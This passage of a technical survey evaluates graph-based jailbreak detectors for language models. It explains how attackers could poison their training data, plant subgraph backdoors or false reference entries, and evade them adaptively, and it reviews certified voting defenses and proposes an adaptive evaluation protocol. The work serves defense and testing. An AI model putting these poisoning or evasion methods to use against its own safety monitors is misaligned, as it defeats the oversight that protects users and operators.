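The published tests of APD, GuardNet, G-Guard and KG-DF cover attacks on the finished system but not poisoning, so the reasons to worry about poisoning come from their designs and from experiments with other graph classifiers. There are defenses with proven guarantees against poisoning, but those designed for graphs are poorly suited to prompt detectors. A voting method from image classification looks more promising.

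### Where untrusted data could enter

| Route | What an attacker would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts collected from users | Submit prompts that may end up in the training set | Shown to be cheap for large web datasets, inferred for prompt detectors |
| Labels produced by another model | Write prompts that the labeling model gets wrong | Damage from wrong labels shown for GNNs on small networks, inferred for prompt detectors |
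| G-Guard's store of labeled questions | Get a mislabeled question into the store | Inferred from the design |
| KG-DF's knowledge graph | Get a false fact into the graph | Inferred from the design |

Fang and Fang trained APD on fixed collections of prompts, and Forough and colleagues generated GuardNet's attacks with programs, so ordinary users had no obvious way to influence the prompts or the attacks. But an operator who wants to keep up with new jailbreaks has good reason to retrain on what users send. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that $60 would have been enough to poison several widely used web datasets. The demonstration shows how cheaply an attacker can insert bad data, but it doesn't establish how much bad data a prompt detector would tolerate.

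Few operators can label millions of prompts by hand, so they may use another model to do it. An attacker can then poison the training set without having access to it, because any prompt that fools the labeling model may be added with the wrong label. Sabanayagam and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single wrong label reduced a graph convolutional network's accuracy by over 17% on a small citation network. In their own example, a social network of karate club members, one wrong label reduced accuracy by 50%. However, these networks have very few labels, and one wrong label among APD's 14,700 training prompts would probably have no noticeable effect.

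The reference data for G-Guard and KG-DF came from benchmarks and language models, which are fairly safe sources, but both teams expect to need newer material. Huang and colleagues want to depend less on a fixed store because new attacks keep appearing, and *KG-DF* lists incremental updates as future work. An attacker could try to add a false entry during each update.

### Choosing what to corrupt

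Poisoning is harder to plan than evasion, because each change to the data produces a different detector. The attacker looks for corrupted data D′ that solves

maximize attack_loss(θ*), where θ* minimizes training_loss(θ, D′).

Here θ is the detector's learned parameters, and D′ must stay within the attacker's budget. This is a two-level problem in which the attacker solves the outer part and the defender solves the inner part by training as usual.

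A toy detector scores how strongly a sentence is about food. Training sets the threshold halfway between the average score of the food sentences and the average of the others. The training set has four food sentences, scoring 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, and four others, scoring 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The attacker wants a sentence that scores 0.248 to pass, and may relabel one food sentence as "other".

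| Relabeled sentence | Average, food | Average, other | New threshold | Target sentence (0.248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.325 | 0.125 | 0.225 | Flagged |
| 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.180 | 0.240 | Flagged |
| 0.35 | 0.317 | 0.170 | 0.243 | Flagged |
| 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.247 | Flagged |
| 0.25 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.250 | Allowed |

Only the last choice works, and it's the hardest to notice, because an honest labeler could easily make the same mistake with a borderline sentence.

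Finding it took four rounds of training. With 14,700 prompts, there are nearly six quintillion ways to choose five labels, and testing each one would take another round of training. Attackers need a shortcut, and the best-known one for graphs is Metattack, from Zügner and Günnemann's *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019).

Metattack treats the training graph itself as something to optimize. It trains a model, then works back through the training steps to estimate how a small change in each edge would affect the final model's errors. This estimate is called the meta-gradient. As *DeepInsight* (2021) explains, the attack then flips the edge between the nodes u and v that have the highest value of

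meta-gradient × (1 − 2a_uv),

where a_uv is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. The factor in brackets reverses the sign for existing edges, because the attacker can only remove those. The attack repeats these steps until the budget runs out. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients against models that predict missing edges.

Lei and colleagues found Metattack too weak to separate good defenses from bad ones in graphs whose nodes carry text, so they instead used a heuristic attack that changed 30% of the edges. The models that did best against this attack included several they call spectral, but these GNNs combine information from distant neighbors and don't take eigenvalues as inputs. Their success therefore doesn't show that a spectral intent classifier would resist poisoning.

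Metattack also relies on training and test nodes being in the same network, where a corrupted edge can affect a test node directly. A poisoned prompt can affect other prompts only through what the detector learns from it, so for prompts, corrupted text and labels matter more than corrupted edges.

In another test, Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes. On one citation network, accuracy fell by 25% for a language model fine-tuned on each node's text and neighbors, but only by 5% to 10% for most GNNs, which could still use the intact links between papers. A prompt detector has no such links between prompts, so it might do worse than these GNNs under the same attack, though few attackers will control 80% of a training set.

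### Backdoors made of subgraphs

A poisoner who wants only certain prompts to pass can plant a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang et al., 2021) and *Graph Backdoor* (Xi et al., 2021) demonstrate this for graph classifiers. The trigger is a small subgraph, for example four nodes all connected to one another. The attacker adds it to some training graphs and gives them the desired label, so the classifier learns to associate the trigger with that label. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed trigger, while Xi and colleagues adapted its edges and node features to each graph.

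Three numbers describe such an attack: the share of training graphs with the trigger, the success rate on test graphs that contain it, and the loss of accuracy on clean graphs. Attackers usually avoid detection mainly by keeping the last number small. Suppose someone put a trigger into 147 of APD's 14,700 training prompts, and accuracy on clean prompts fell from 92.3% to 92.1%. The drop would be well within the sampling error of APD's test, so it would not reveal the attack.

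It's less clear what a subgraph trigger would look like in a prompt, since the attacker has to produce it with words. GuardNet connects every pair of tokens in a short prompt, so the edges can't form a distinctive pattern. A backdoor there would have to work through the node features. A rare phrase would do that, but it would also work as a trigger in a detector that doesn't use a graph. In longer prompts, an unusual grammatical construction might work as a subgraph trigger if the parser handled it consistently.

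A spectral detector could learn a less visible trigger. A single out-of-place word can sharply lower λ2 in a dense prompt graph. If many of the mislabeled training prompts each contained a different out-of-place word, the detector might learn that a low λ2 means "harmless". A search for repeated phrases would miss this, but the operator could compare the distribution of λ2 between old and new training data, separately for each label. The comparison takes little effort, though nobody has shown that such a backdoor works.

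### False entries in a reference store

A false entry in G-Guard's store would take effect faster than poisoned training data but would affect fewer questions. G-Guard adds only the closest labeled question to the graph, so the entry affects only conversations near its subject. Its effect also ends as soon as the operator deletes it, whereas removing the effect of a bad training prompt normally requires retraining.

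When a false entry does apply, it could decide the classification. Huang and colleagues report that the retrieved question raised G-Guard's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.96 on conversations built from GPT-4o's questions. The classifier clearly uses the label and has no independent way to check it.

The message-passing rule from the toy food detector shows how much influence one reference can have. Suppose the user's question and its three entities each have a score of 0.6, where 1 means harmful, and the detector flags questions above 0.55. Each entity has an edge of weight 1 to the question. The reference has a score of 1 if labeled "harmful" and 0 if labeled "benign", and its edge has a weight of 0.9.

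| References | All labels correct ("harmful") | One false label ("benign") | All labels false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with weight 0.9 | 0.673 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| One, with weight limited to 0.3 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.558 |
| Five, sharing a weight of 0.9 | 0.673 | 0.637 | 0.490 |

With a single reference at full weight, one false label gets the question through. Limiting the weight prevents that, but it also reduces the benefit of a correct label, which was the reason for adding the reference. Spreading the weight over five references keeps the full benefit and still withstands one false label. It fails if the attacker manages to add five near-copies of the same false entry, so the operator would also have to remove near-duplicates. (G-Guard's own network has learned weights, and could rely on the reference more or less than this rule does.)

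KG-DF's graph would be hard to check by hand. It covers safety and general knowledge in 31 categories, each with eight subcategories. KG-DF prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo for 200 sentences per subcategory, or 49,600 in total. The same model then reduces the sentences to facts, each consisting of two entities and a relation.

KG-DF gives the protected model the closest fact as a warning. When KG-DF put the warning next to the prompt, 13% of attacks succeeded, but none succeeded when the model first had to restate the warning and judge the prompt against it. A model that relies this heavily on true warnings may also rely on false ones. An entry stating that home baking is illegal could make it refuse bread recipes, and one describing a forbidden activity as lawful could give it reassurance instead of a warning.

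The damage from that would depend on the model, because its own safety training remains in place. In *KG-DF*'s tests, an automated attack called PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-7B 88% of the time without a defense and 6% of the time with the knowledge graph. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 4% and 0%. Corrupting the whole graph could therefore remove far more protection from Vicuna than from Llama 2.

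### Certificates for a few dozen labels

Sabanayagam and colleagues' method, LabelCert, certifies verdicts against wrong training labels by solving the two-level problem exactly. It assumes an infinitely wide network, for which training gives the same result as a type of support vector machine. The conditions for an optimal support vector machine are known equations, so they can replace the inner training problem. This leaves a single optimization problem with some yes-or-no variables, which standard software can solve.

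The researchers tested LabelCert on a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network with 20 labeled papers. For a graph convolutional network, they certified that 86.4% of predictions would stay the same after any single label change, 55.6% after two and 46.8% after three. In these tests, the attacker had to choose one set of changes for all the test papers. When the attacker could choose a different set for each paper, LabelCert could not certify any prediction against four changes. The second setting fits an attacker who only wants to get one prompt past a detector.

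LabelCert can't handle training sets as large as a prompt detector's. It needs three binary variables per label, which comes to 44,100 for APD, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts LabelCert's practical limit at 100 to 200 labels.

A related method, QPCert, covers changes to node features, including backdoors. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) assume that the defender has verified some nodes and that the attacker can shift the features of the others only slightly. Their main tests again used ten labeled papers per class, with features from a sentence encoder. But a slightly shifted embedding may not correspond to any text, and replacing a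 whole sentence would probably exceed the limit on how far features can shift.

### Certificates based on voting

Voting methods scale better. PGNNCert, from *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, splits every training graph into 60 pieces and trains 60 classifiers, each on one piece of every graph, so a changed edge affects at most one classifier's training data. The table gives certified accuracy on two sets of protein graphs, by the number of edges the attacker may change in the entire training set.

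| Dataset and version | 0 edges | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, divided by edge | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Proteins, divided by node | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD, divided by edge | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
| DD, divided by node | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

Both datasets have only two classes, so even the results for five edges are weak.

PGNNCert also doesn't certify against mislabeled prompts, the most likely attack on a prompt detector, although it does cover corrupted edges, nodes and features. Each piece of a graph keeps the whole graph's label, so a single mislabeled prompt puts a wrong label into the training data of all 60 classifiers.

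The researchers also ran Metattack against PGNNCert on a citation network. Accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1% after 40 changes, or about 0.5% of the network's edges. They don't report how an undefended model did under the same attack.

ST-GPA, the newest of these methods, covers wrong labels. Gosch and colleagues divide a network's labels among many classifiers and use each classifier's few labels to guess more. With 80 classifiers on Cora-ML, each had only about ten labels for seven classes, and their combined accuracy was about 40%. Adding the guessed labels brought it back to between 70% and 80%. On the two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% accuracy with 5% of the labels wrong and 36.2% with 10% wrong, close to LabelCert's 68.7% and 32.6%.

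The guesses rely on linked papers having the same topic, and in synthetic networks the method helped only when at least 60% of the links joined nodes of the same class. Prompts don't come with links to one another. An operator could link similar prompts, but similar wording is a poor guide to whether two prompts belong to the same class, because a small change can make a harmful request harmless.

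A prompt detector may not need the guesses, however, because ST-GPA solves a problem that comes from dividing up one network. An operator can divide a set of prompts by whole prompts, which leaves every graph intact. The original voting method, by Levine and Feizi (2021), divides a set of images in the same way. Gosch and colleagues report that, with 50,000 training images in 1,000 groups, it certified 50% accuracy against 392 wrong labels. Those images had ten classes, so 50% was well above chance, but it wouldn't be for a detector that only chooses between "allow" and "block".

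Splitting APD's training set into 100 groups would put 147 prompts in each. If the 100 classifiers trained on them voted 90 to 10 to block a prompt, 39 poisoned training prompts could at most narrow the vote to 51 to 49. The certificate would cover both mislabeled and newly added prompts, provided that each prompt's own text determines its group. It would also limit backdoors. If classifiers trained on clean data would vote 90 to 10 to block a prompt containing the trigger, planting that trigger in 39 training prompts couldn't change the verdict.

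But 39 prompts are only 0.27% of the training set. Covering 1% of it would take at least 295 groups of about 50 prompts, even if every classifier agreed. Nobody has measured how well a graph-based detector can learn from 50 prompts. All the classifiers could share a pretrained encoder, but the operator couldn't fine-tune it on the full training set, because one poisoned prompt could then influence every vote.

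Gosch and colleagues' version of the voting theorem separates data known to be clean from data that may be poisoned. Every classifier can train on all the clean data, and only the rest has to be divided among them. Suppose an operator had verified 10,000 prompts and divided the other 4,700 into 200 groups. Each classifier would train on the 10,000 and about 24 others, so most votes would be nearly unanimous and could withstand almost 100 poisoned prompts. But 24 prompts among 10,000 teach a classifier very little, so the detector would be slow to learn about new jailbreaks from its users.

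### Checking data at the source

This use of clean data requires provenance, a record of where each item came from. For a prompt, the record would include the account that sent it, the date, and the person or model that labeled it. If an account turns out to be malicious, the operator can find and remove everything it contributed. The operator can also use the record to limit how many training prompts any one account supplies, although an attacker with many accounts can get around the limit.

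Removing duplicates reduces the influence of anyone who submits the same thing many times. The operator would have to compare embeddings, because changing one word defeats exact matching. Removing the near-duplicates found this way may also discard useful variants of real attacks. A milder rule is to keep near-duplicates with the same label and send those with opposite labels to a human reviewer. In G-Guard's store, where a single nearest question supplies the label, conflicting labels deserve review even if nobody suspects an attack.

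A random audit can detect widespread corruption but will probably miss a few bad entries. A random sample of 300 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one false entry if 1% are false, but only about a 3% chance if five of the 49,600 sentences behind KG-DF's graph are false. Reviewers would do better to start with the entries that most influence the detector's verdicts. For G-Guard, the operator could run test conversations with and without the retrieved question, and check by hand every entry that changes a verdict.

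The test prompts need a separate, trusted source. If the operator sets aside part of the collected data for testing, any systematic labeling error will affect the test data too, and a detector that has learned the error will appear to be correct. A few hundred prompts that people wrote and labeled independently would be more informative. They still wouldn't reveal a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain the trigger.

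## What evasion costs an attacker who knows the detector

An attacker who can't corrupt a detector's training data has to get a prompt past the trained detector. Nobody appears to have measured how hard this is against APD, GuardNet or G-Guard when the attacker knows how they work. The closest measurements are for detectors that monitor a model's internal state, and the results vary widely. One such detector missed 90% of the attacks designed for it on one model, while another missed only 7%. The attack on the second detector may have been poorly targeted, so the 7% may understate how easily it can be evaded.

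### What counts as evasion

The evasion cost of a request is the least effort that turns it into a prompt with three properties: the detector allows the prompt, the protected model answers it, and the answer gives the attacker what the original request asked for. If c(p) is the effort of finding prompt p,

evasion cost = min c(p), over all prompts p with all three properties.

The attacker's effort can mean words edited, queries sent or computation used. Computation on the attacker's own machine only costs money, but every query gives the operator a chance to notice the attacker and close the account.

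For example, a toy detector might flag any question containing both a word for sharpening and a word for a knife. The original question is "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?"

| New wording | Words changed | Detector allows it | Model answers it | Answer is useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I buy a kitchen knife? | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| How do I shxq a kitchen knife? | 1 | Yes | No, it asks what "shxq" means | – |
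| How do I fix a dull knife? | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker here needs one word to fool the detector and two to also get a useful answer. Evasion requires both, so it can never take fewer words than fooling the detector alone.

The table can't rule out a one-word evasion that nobody has thought of. Published attacks have the same limitation, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to evade the detector. Only a certificate can establish a lower bound.

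The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on how often the rewordings that fool the detector get useful answers from the model. Suppose one rewording in ten gets past the detector, one in five gets an answer, and half of the answers are useful. If these chances are independent, an attacker needs about 100 attempts per useful answer, compared with 10 to fool the detector. The attacker needs more attempts if the wordings that fool the detector also tend to confuse the model.

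When an attacker knows the detector, having to evade it can lower the attack's success rate very little. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if it both draws a harmful answer and escapes detection. One of the detectors it tests, HiddenDetect, compares the model's internal state with a direction associated with refusals. An attack designed for HiddenDetect drew harmful answers from Llama 2 in 81% of attempts, and in 78% of attempts it also escaped detection. On Vicuna both figures were 90%.

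The definition also has to cover detectors that edit a prompt instead of blocking it. APD and GuardNet both remove the parts they classify as malicious and forward the rest, so an attacker can succeed with a flagged prompt if enough of the request survives. APD detected 92.3% of adversarial prompts, but harmful outputs fell by only 87.4%. Some edited prompts probably still produced harmful outputs, unless the attacks that APD missed were the ones most likely to succeed.

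GuardNet's token filter found 90.8% of the adversarial tokens in the LLM-Fuzzer prompts, but more than a third of the tokens it marked were harmless. Forough and colleagues don't report how the language model responded to the filtered prompts.

### What APD's graph features put at stake

Without its graph features, APD detected 85.3% of adversarial prompts instead of 92.3%. Fang and Fang's main test sets contained about 1,425 adversarial prompts, so the seven-point drop is about 100 prompts. False positives also rose, so the drop would probably be larger at equal false positive rates.

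An attacker who scrambles the graph could still push detection below 85.3%, because a misleading feature can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose a toy detector of food sentences weights a text score by 0.6 and a graph score by 0.4, and flags a sentence when the total exceeds 0.5. A sentence about bread scores 0.7 on both, so its total is 0.7. If the graph score is missing and the detector uses the text alone, the total is still 0.7. If a rewording lowers the graph score to 0.1 but leaves the text score unchanged, the total falls to 0.46 and the detector misses a sentence it would have caught using the text alone.

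Fang and Fang write that they disabled individual modules, but they don't mention retraining. The 85.3% therefore comes from either a classifier that never learned to rely on the graph or one that lost an input it was trained to use. Neither case shows what happens when the classifier relies on a misleading graph.

*TrustGLM* offers some support from another setting, language models that classify the nodes of a graph. When an attacker changed the graph's edges, performance seemed to drop more in the models that relied more on its structure.

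Fang and Fang could estimate the danger without building an attack. They could replace the graph features of each adversarial prompt with those of a randomly chosen harmless prompt, keep the text features, and count how many verdicts change. If detection stayed near 85%, an attacker would have little to gain from altering the graph. A fall to 40% would be a serious warning, although some of those combinations might be impossible to produce with actual wording.

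### Why fixed tests aren't enough

None of the three teams tested its detector against an attacker who adapts to it. Forough and colleagues' threat model assumes an attacker with no insight into GuardNet's features. Huang and colleagues say G-Guard's effectiveness against unseen types of attack is uncertain.

The detector JBShield flags a prompt only if two signals in the model's internal state are both strong, one for toxic content and one for jailbreaks. Its developers reported that in some settings no attacks succeeded. But Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, aimed an attack at the detector itself and succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% of the time in the one where the attack worked best. The attack weakened the toxicity signal and left the jailbreak signal strong, which was enough because JBShield requires both.

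A detector that flagged a prompt only when both its text and its graph looked harmful would have the same weakness, because an attacker could change whichever was easier. Flagging a prompt when either looks harmful would remove that choice but produce more false positives.

Derya and Sunar call adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible safety claims. They cite earlier work in which attackers defeated other defenses that had looked strong by optimizing against them.

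### SpectralGuard under attack

*SpectralGuard* comes closest to an adaptive test of a spectral detector. It protects state space models against texts that destroy their running memory rather than filtering harmful requests, but it relies on eigenvalues, and its tests include attackers who know this. One version of the detector monitors a single layer of the model, and the other combines measurements from all 24.

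| Version | What the attacker takes into account | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Nothing about the detector | 70% | 67% | 0.619 |
| One layer | The alarm threshold | 30% | 32% | 0.370 |
| 24 layers | Nothing about the detector | 98% | 6% | 0.961 |
| 24 layers | The alarm threshold | 96% | 6% | 0.950 |
| 24 layers | The measurements from all layers | 80% | 10% | 0.842 |

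The single-layer version hardly worked even before the adaptive attack, since it flagged harmless texts almost as often as attacks. The adaptive attack reduced both rates, so F1 dropped mostly because the detector flagged fewer texts overall.

The 24-layer version worked, and the attacker gained more than the fall from 0.961 to 0.842 suggests. The share of attacks the detector missed rose from 2% to 20%, and false positives also increased. The strongest test used only 200 texts, so these figures are rough.

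However, some of the missed attacks may have been useless, because an attack on memory has to damage the memory as well as escape detection. Without adaptation, the attack reduced the model's average accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%. The paper doesn't report accuracy under the adaptive attack, which kept the spectral radius close to that of ordinary text. According to the paper's theory, a text with a normal radius leaves the memory largely intact. If so, the attacker loses more by evading the detector than the 20% suggests, but only measuring the model's accuracy could confirm this.

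Another test measured whether attacks prepared on a small model would work on a larger one. Of 50 such attacks, 14 got past the larger model's detector, and the paper treats the 72% that it blocked as early evidence of robustness. But the detector appears to be the single-layer version, which flagged 72.4% of harmless texts on the same model, so it probably blocked the attacks no more often than it would have blocked harmless texts.

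The high scores may also partly reflect differences in vocabulary and word order. The harmless texts in the main tests came from Wikipedia, and at least some of the attack texts were shuffled words. In a side test on the language model GPT-2, a control that used only the words separated attacks from harmless texts perfectly. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from that side test, but it doesn't report the same control for the main results.

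The paper also argues that an attacker has to choose between damaging the spectrum and keeping the wording inconspicuous. Its data only partly support this. No attack was both damaging and invisible to a word-based detector, but in the most damaging family of attacks, those that shifted the spectrum more were also harder for that detector to catch. As the researcher raised one setting from 0 to 1, the largest shift in the spectral radius grew from 0.08 to 0.56 and the word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.70, so the data don't rule out a better attack.

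### A detector that let through 7%

After breaking JBShield, Derya and Sunar built a detector of their own, called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It isn't graph-based, but like the graphs of internal activity it follows a prompt through several layers of the model. At three layers and the last five tokens, it measures how well the model's internal state lines up with a direction linked to refusal. That gives 15 numbers. RTV flags the prompt if they are unlike both those of typical harmless prompts and those of typical harmful ones. (It leaves plainly harmful prompts to the model, which normally refuses them.)

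They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design, data and threshold, allowing up to 600 search steps per prompt.

| | Attack on JBShield | Best attack on RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Average search steps per prompt | 39.6 | 514.5 |
| Search steps per success | About 74 | About 7,350 |

The attack on RTV took 13 times as many steps per prompt, the figure Derya and Sunar give, and about 100 times as many per success. Successful attacks needed only 181 steps on average, while most of the others used all 600 without finding anything. We don't know how many steps those would have needed, if they could succeed at all. With seven successes in 100 prompts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%.

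The researchers attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals. They argue that avoiding a refusal requires pushing the model's internal state away from the refusal direction, while resembling a harmless prompt requires the opposite. The attack avoided a refusal for 95% of prompts, so the hard part was getting past RTV.

Their measurements don't fit this explanation very well, though. At the layer the attack targets, harmless prompts have positive values and harmful prompts negative ones. The earlier attack prompts, which often avoided refusal, are in between. On that evidence, avoiding refusal and looking harmless require moving in the same direction.

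The formula that guided the attack has a more basic problem. The search keeps changes that lower a total score, and one term is meant to lower that score as the prompt becomes more like harmless prompts. As printed, the term falls as the prompt becomes less like them. Its effect is also very small. At the weight the researchers used, moving from the typical distance of an attack prompt (7.1) to that of a harmless one (2.7) changes the term by about 0.012, while the main part of the score, a sum over two layers, can range from −2 to 2.

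The formula may be misprinted. But the researchers tried five weights on 20 prompts and the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hindered the attack. If they ran the formula as printed, the attack was barely optimized to evade RTV, and the 7% figure is little evidence of what a competent attacker could do.

RTV's detection rate also depends on its threshold, which was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, far too many for a public service. At a false positive rate of 1%, RTV caught only 81% of the attacks designed for JBShield, down from 100%. Derya and Sunar don't report how the adaptive attack did at that stricter setting.

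An attacker might also do better by ignoring RTV. It detected only 58% of 50 prompts from PAIR, a program that has a language model write fluent jailbreaks without any information about RTV. Derya and Sunar don't report how many of the 42% it missed also got a useful answer. That number could depend heavily on the protected model, as PAIR's success did in the *KG-DF* tests. The effort needed to evade RTV depends on the easiest attack that works, whether or not that attack uses inside knowledge.

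All of these tests used one model, Llama-3-8B.

### EigenShield's adaptive attacks

*EigenShield* (Darabi, Naik and colleagues, 2026) is another spectral defense with results labeled "adaptive". It computes the main directions in which a model's embeddings vary and keeps those that stay stable under perturbation. It then projects each input onto these directions before the model uses it, discarding everything else. The defense filters each prompt but does not classify it as harmful or harmless, so an attack succeeds if the model still produces harmful output.

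Against Llama 3.1, the strongest of three attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time without the defense and 21.1% with it. The researchers summarize the results as reductions of 60 to 80 percentage points across all models, but the reductions for Qwen2-VL, which also accepts images, were only 34 to 40 points because the attacks succeeded less often without the defense.

The three attacks are published jailbreak programs that adapt their prompts to the language model. Darabi and colleagues don't describe changing any of them to get around EigenShield, so the attacks count as fixed when used to test it.

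Their simulations give a better idea of what such an attacker would aim for. A projection removes the part of a disturbance that lies outside the preserved directions. If the disturbance is at an angle φ to them, a share cos φ of its length survives:

| Angle to the preserved directions | Length that survives | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 5% |
| 60° | 50% | 20% |
| 30° | 87% | 45% |

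The simulated attacks succeeded 80% of the time without the filter. An attacker who knows the preserved directions would look for wordings whose effect lies along them. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that no projection can stop an attack that lines up fully with what the model needs to understand the prompt. The number of words needed to reach a 30° angle determines how hard evasion is, but that number is not yet known.

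The researchers also ignore the attacker's purpose when they score success, because they judge whether an output is harmful with an automatic classifier of toxic language. Under this scoring, a polite and accurate answer to a dangerous question could count as a failed attack, and useless insults as a successful one. Projection could also lower the toxicity score just by making the model less coherent. The researchers state that the filter doesn't degrade harmless content, but their only figures for clean inputs are slightly lower toxicity scores, which don't measure usefulness.

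### A test for graph-based detectors

An evaluation of APD or GuardNet should measure whether the graph makes the detector harder to evade than a text classifier. That requires two detectors trained on the same prompts, with the same encoder and about the same number of parameters, one with a graph and one without. The detectors' thresholds should give both the same false positive rate, for example 1%. Measuring a rate of 1% to within 0.3 percentage points takes about 4,200 harmless prompts.

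Each detector would then face attackers with different knowledge:

| Attacker | What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing about the detector | Submit prompts written in advance |
| Black-box | The verdict on each query | Revise each prompt over 10, 100 or 1,000 queries |
| Gray-box | The design, encoder and parser | Rebuild the graph of every draft, train a surrogate, and send the same numbers of queries |
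| White-box | Everything, including the weights | Optimize against the detector itself, within a fixed amount of computation |

The word budget could range from one changed word to a complete rewrite, with added words counted separately from replaced ones because some certificates cover only additions. The attacker should be allowed to make any change within that budget. Limiting the attack to wordings that change λ2, for instance, would miss ways to evade the detector with fewer word changes.

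Two people who don't know which detector a prompt evaded could check that it preserves the original request. They would compare the model's answer with the answer a model without safeguards gives to the original wording. A first version of the test could use an innocent topic such as baking instead of harmful prompts. Researchers would instruct the model to refuse questions about baking and train the detectors to block them. Anyone can judge whether an answer explains how to bake bread, and the researchers could publish every prompt. A rule in the instructions is probably easier to get around than safety training, so this version would underestimate the effort an attacker needs, but it would still be useful for comparing the two detectors.

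Computing time shouldn't be an obstacle. At GuardNet's fastest reported speed, 1,000 queries for each of 200 requests would take a little over two hours. With prompts as long as those from LLM-Fuzzer, they would take about 44 hours, plus the time the language model needs to answer.

The results should show the share of requests that get past the detector at each query budget. An average number of queries would be misleading, because a request still blocked after 1,000 queries would need an unknown number above that, and counting it as 1,000 makes the detector look weaker than it is. The sample also needs to be large, because with 200 different requests per detector, a difference between 30% and 40% would be barely statistically significant. Testing both detectors on the same requests would make the comparison more precise.

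False positives also need to be measured on harmless prompts that the attack program has reworded within the same budget. A detector may catch attacks only because they look machine-edited. It would then also block harmless questions that people have polished with a writing assistant, and testing on ordinary harmless prompts wouldn't reveal this.

Suppose an attacker has to change five words to get half of the requests past the text classifier alone. If adding the graph raises that number to 12, the graph makes the detector more robust. If the number stays at five, the graph may still improve accuracy on ordinary traffic, but it adds no protection against an attacker who adapts. The number could even fall below five, because the graph is another input that a reworded prompt can distort.
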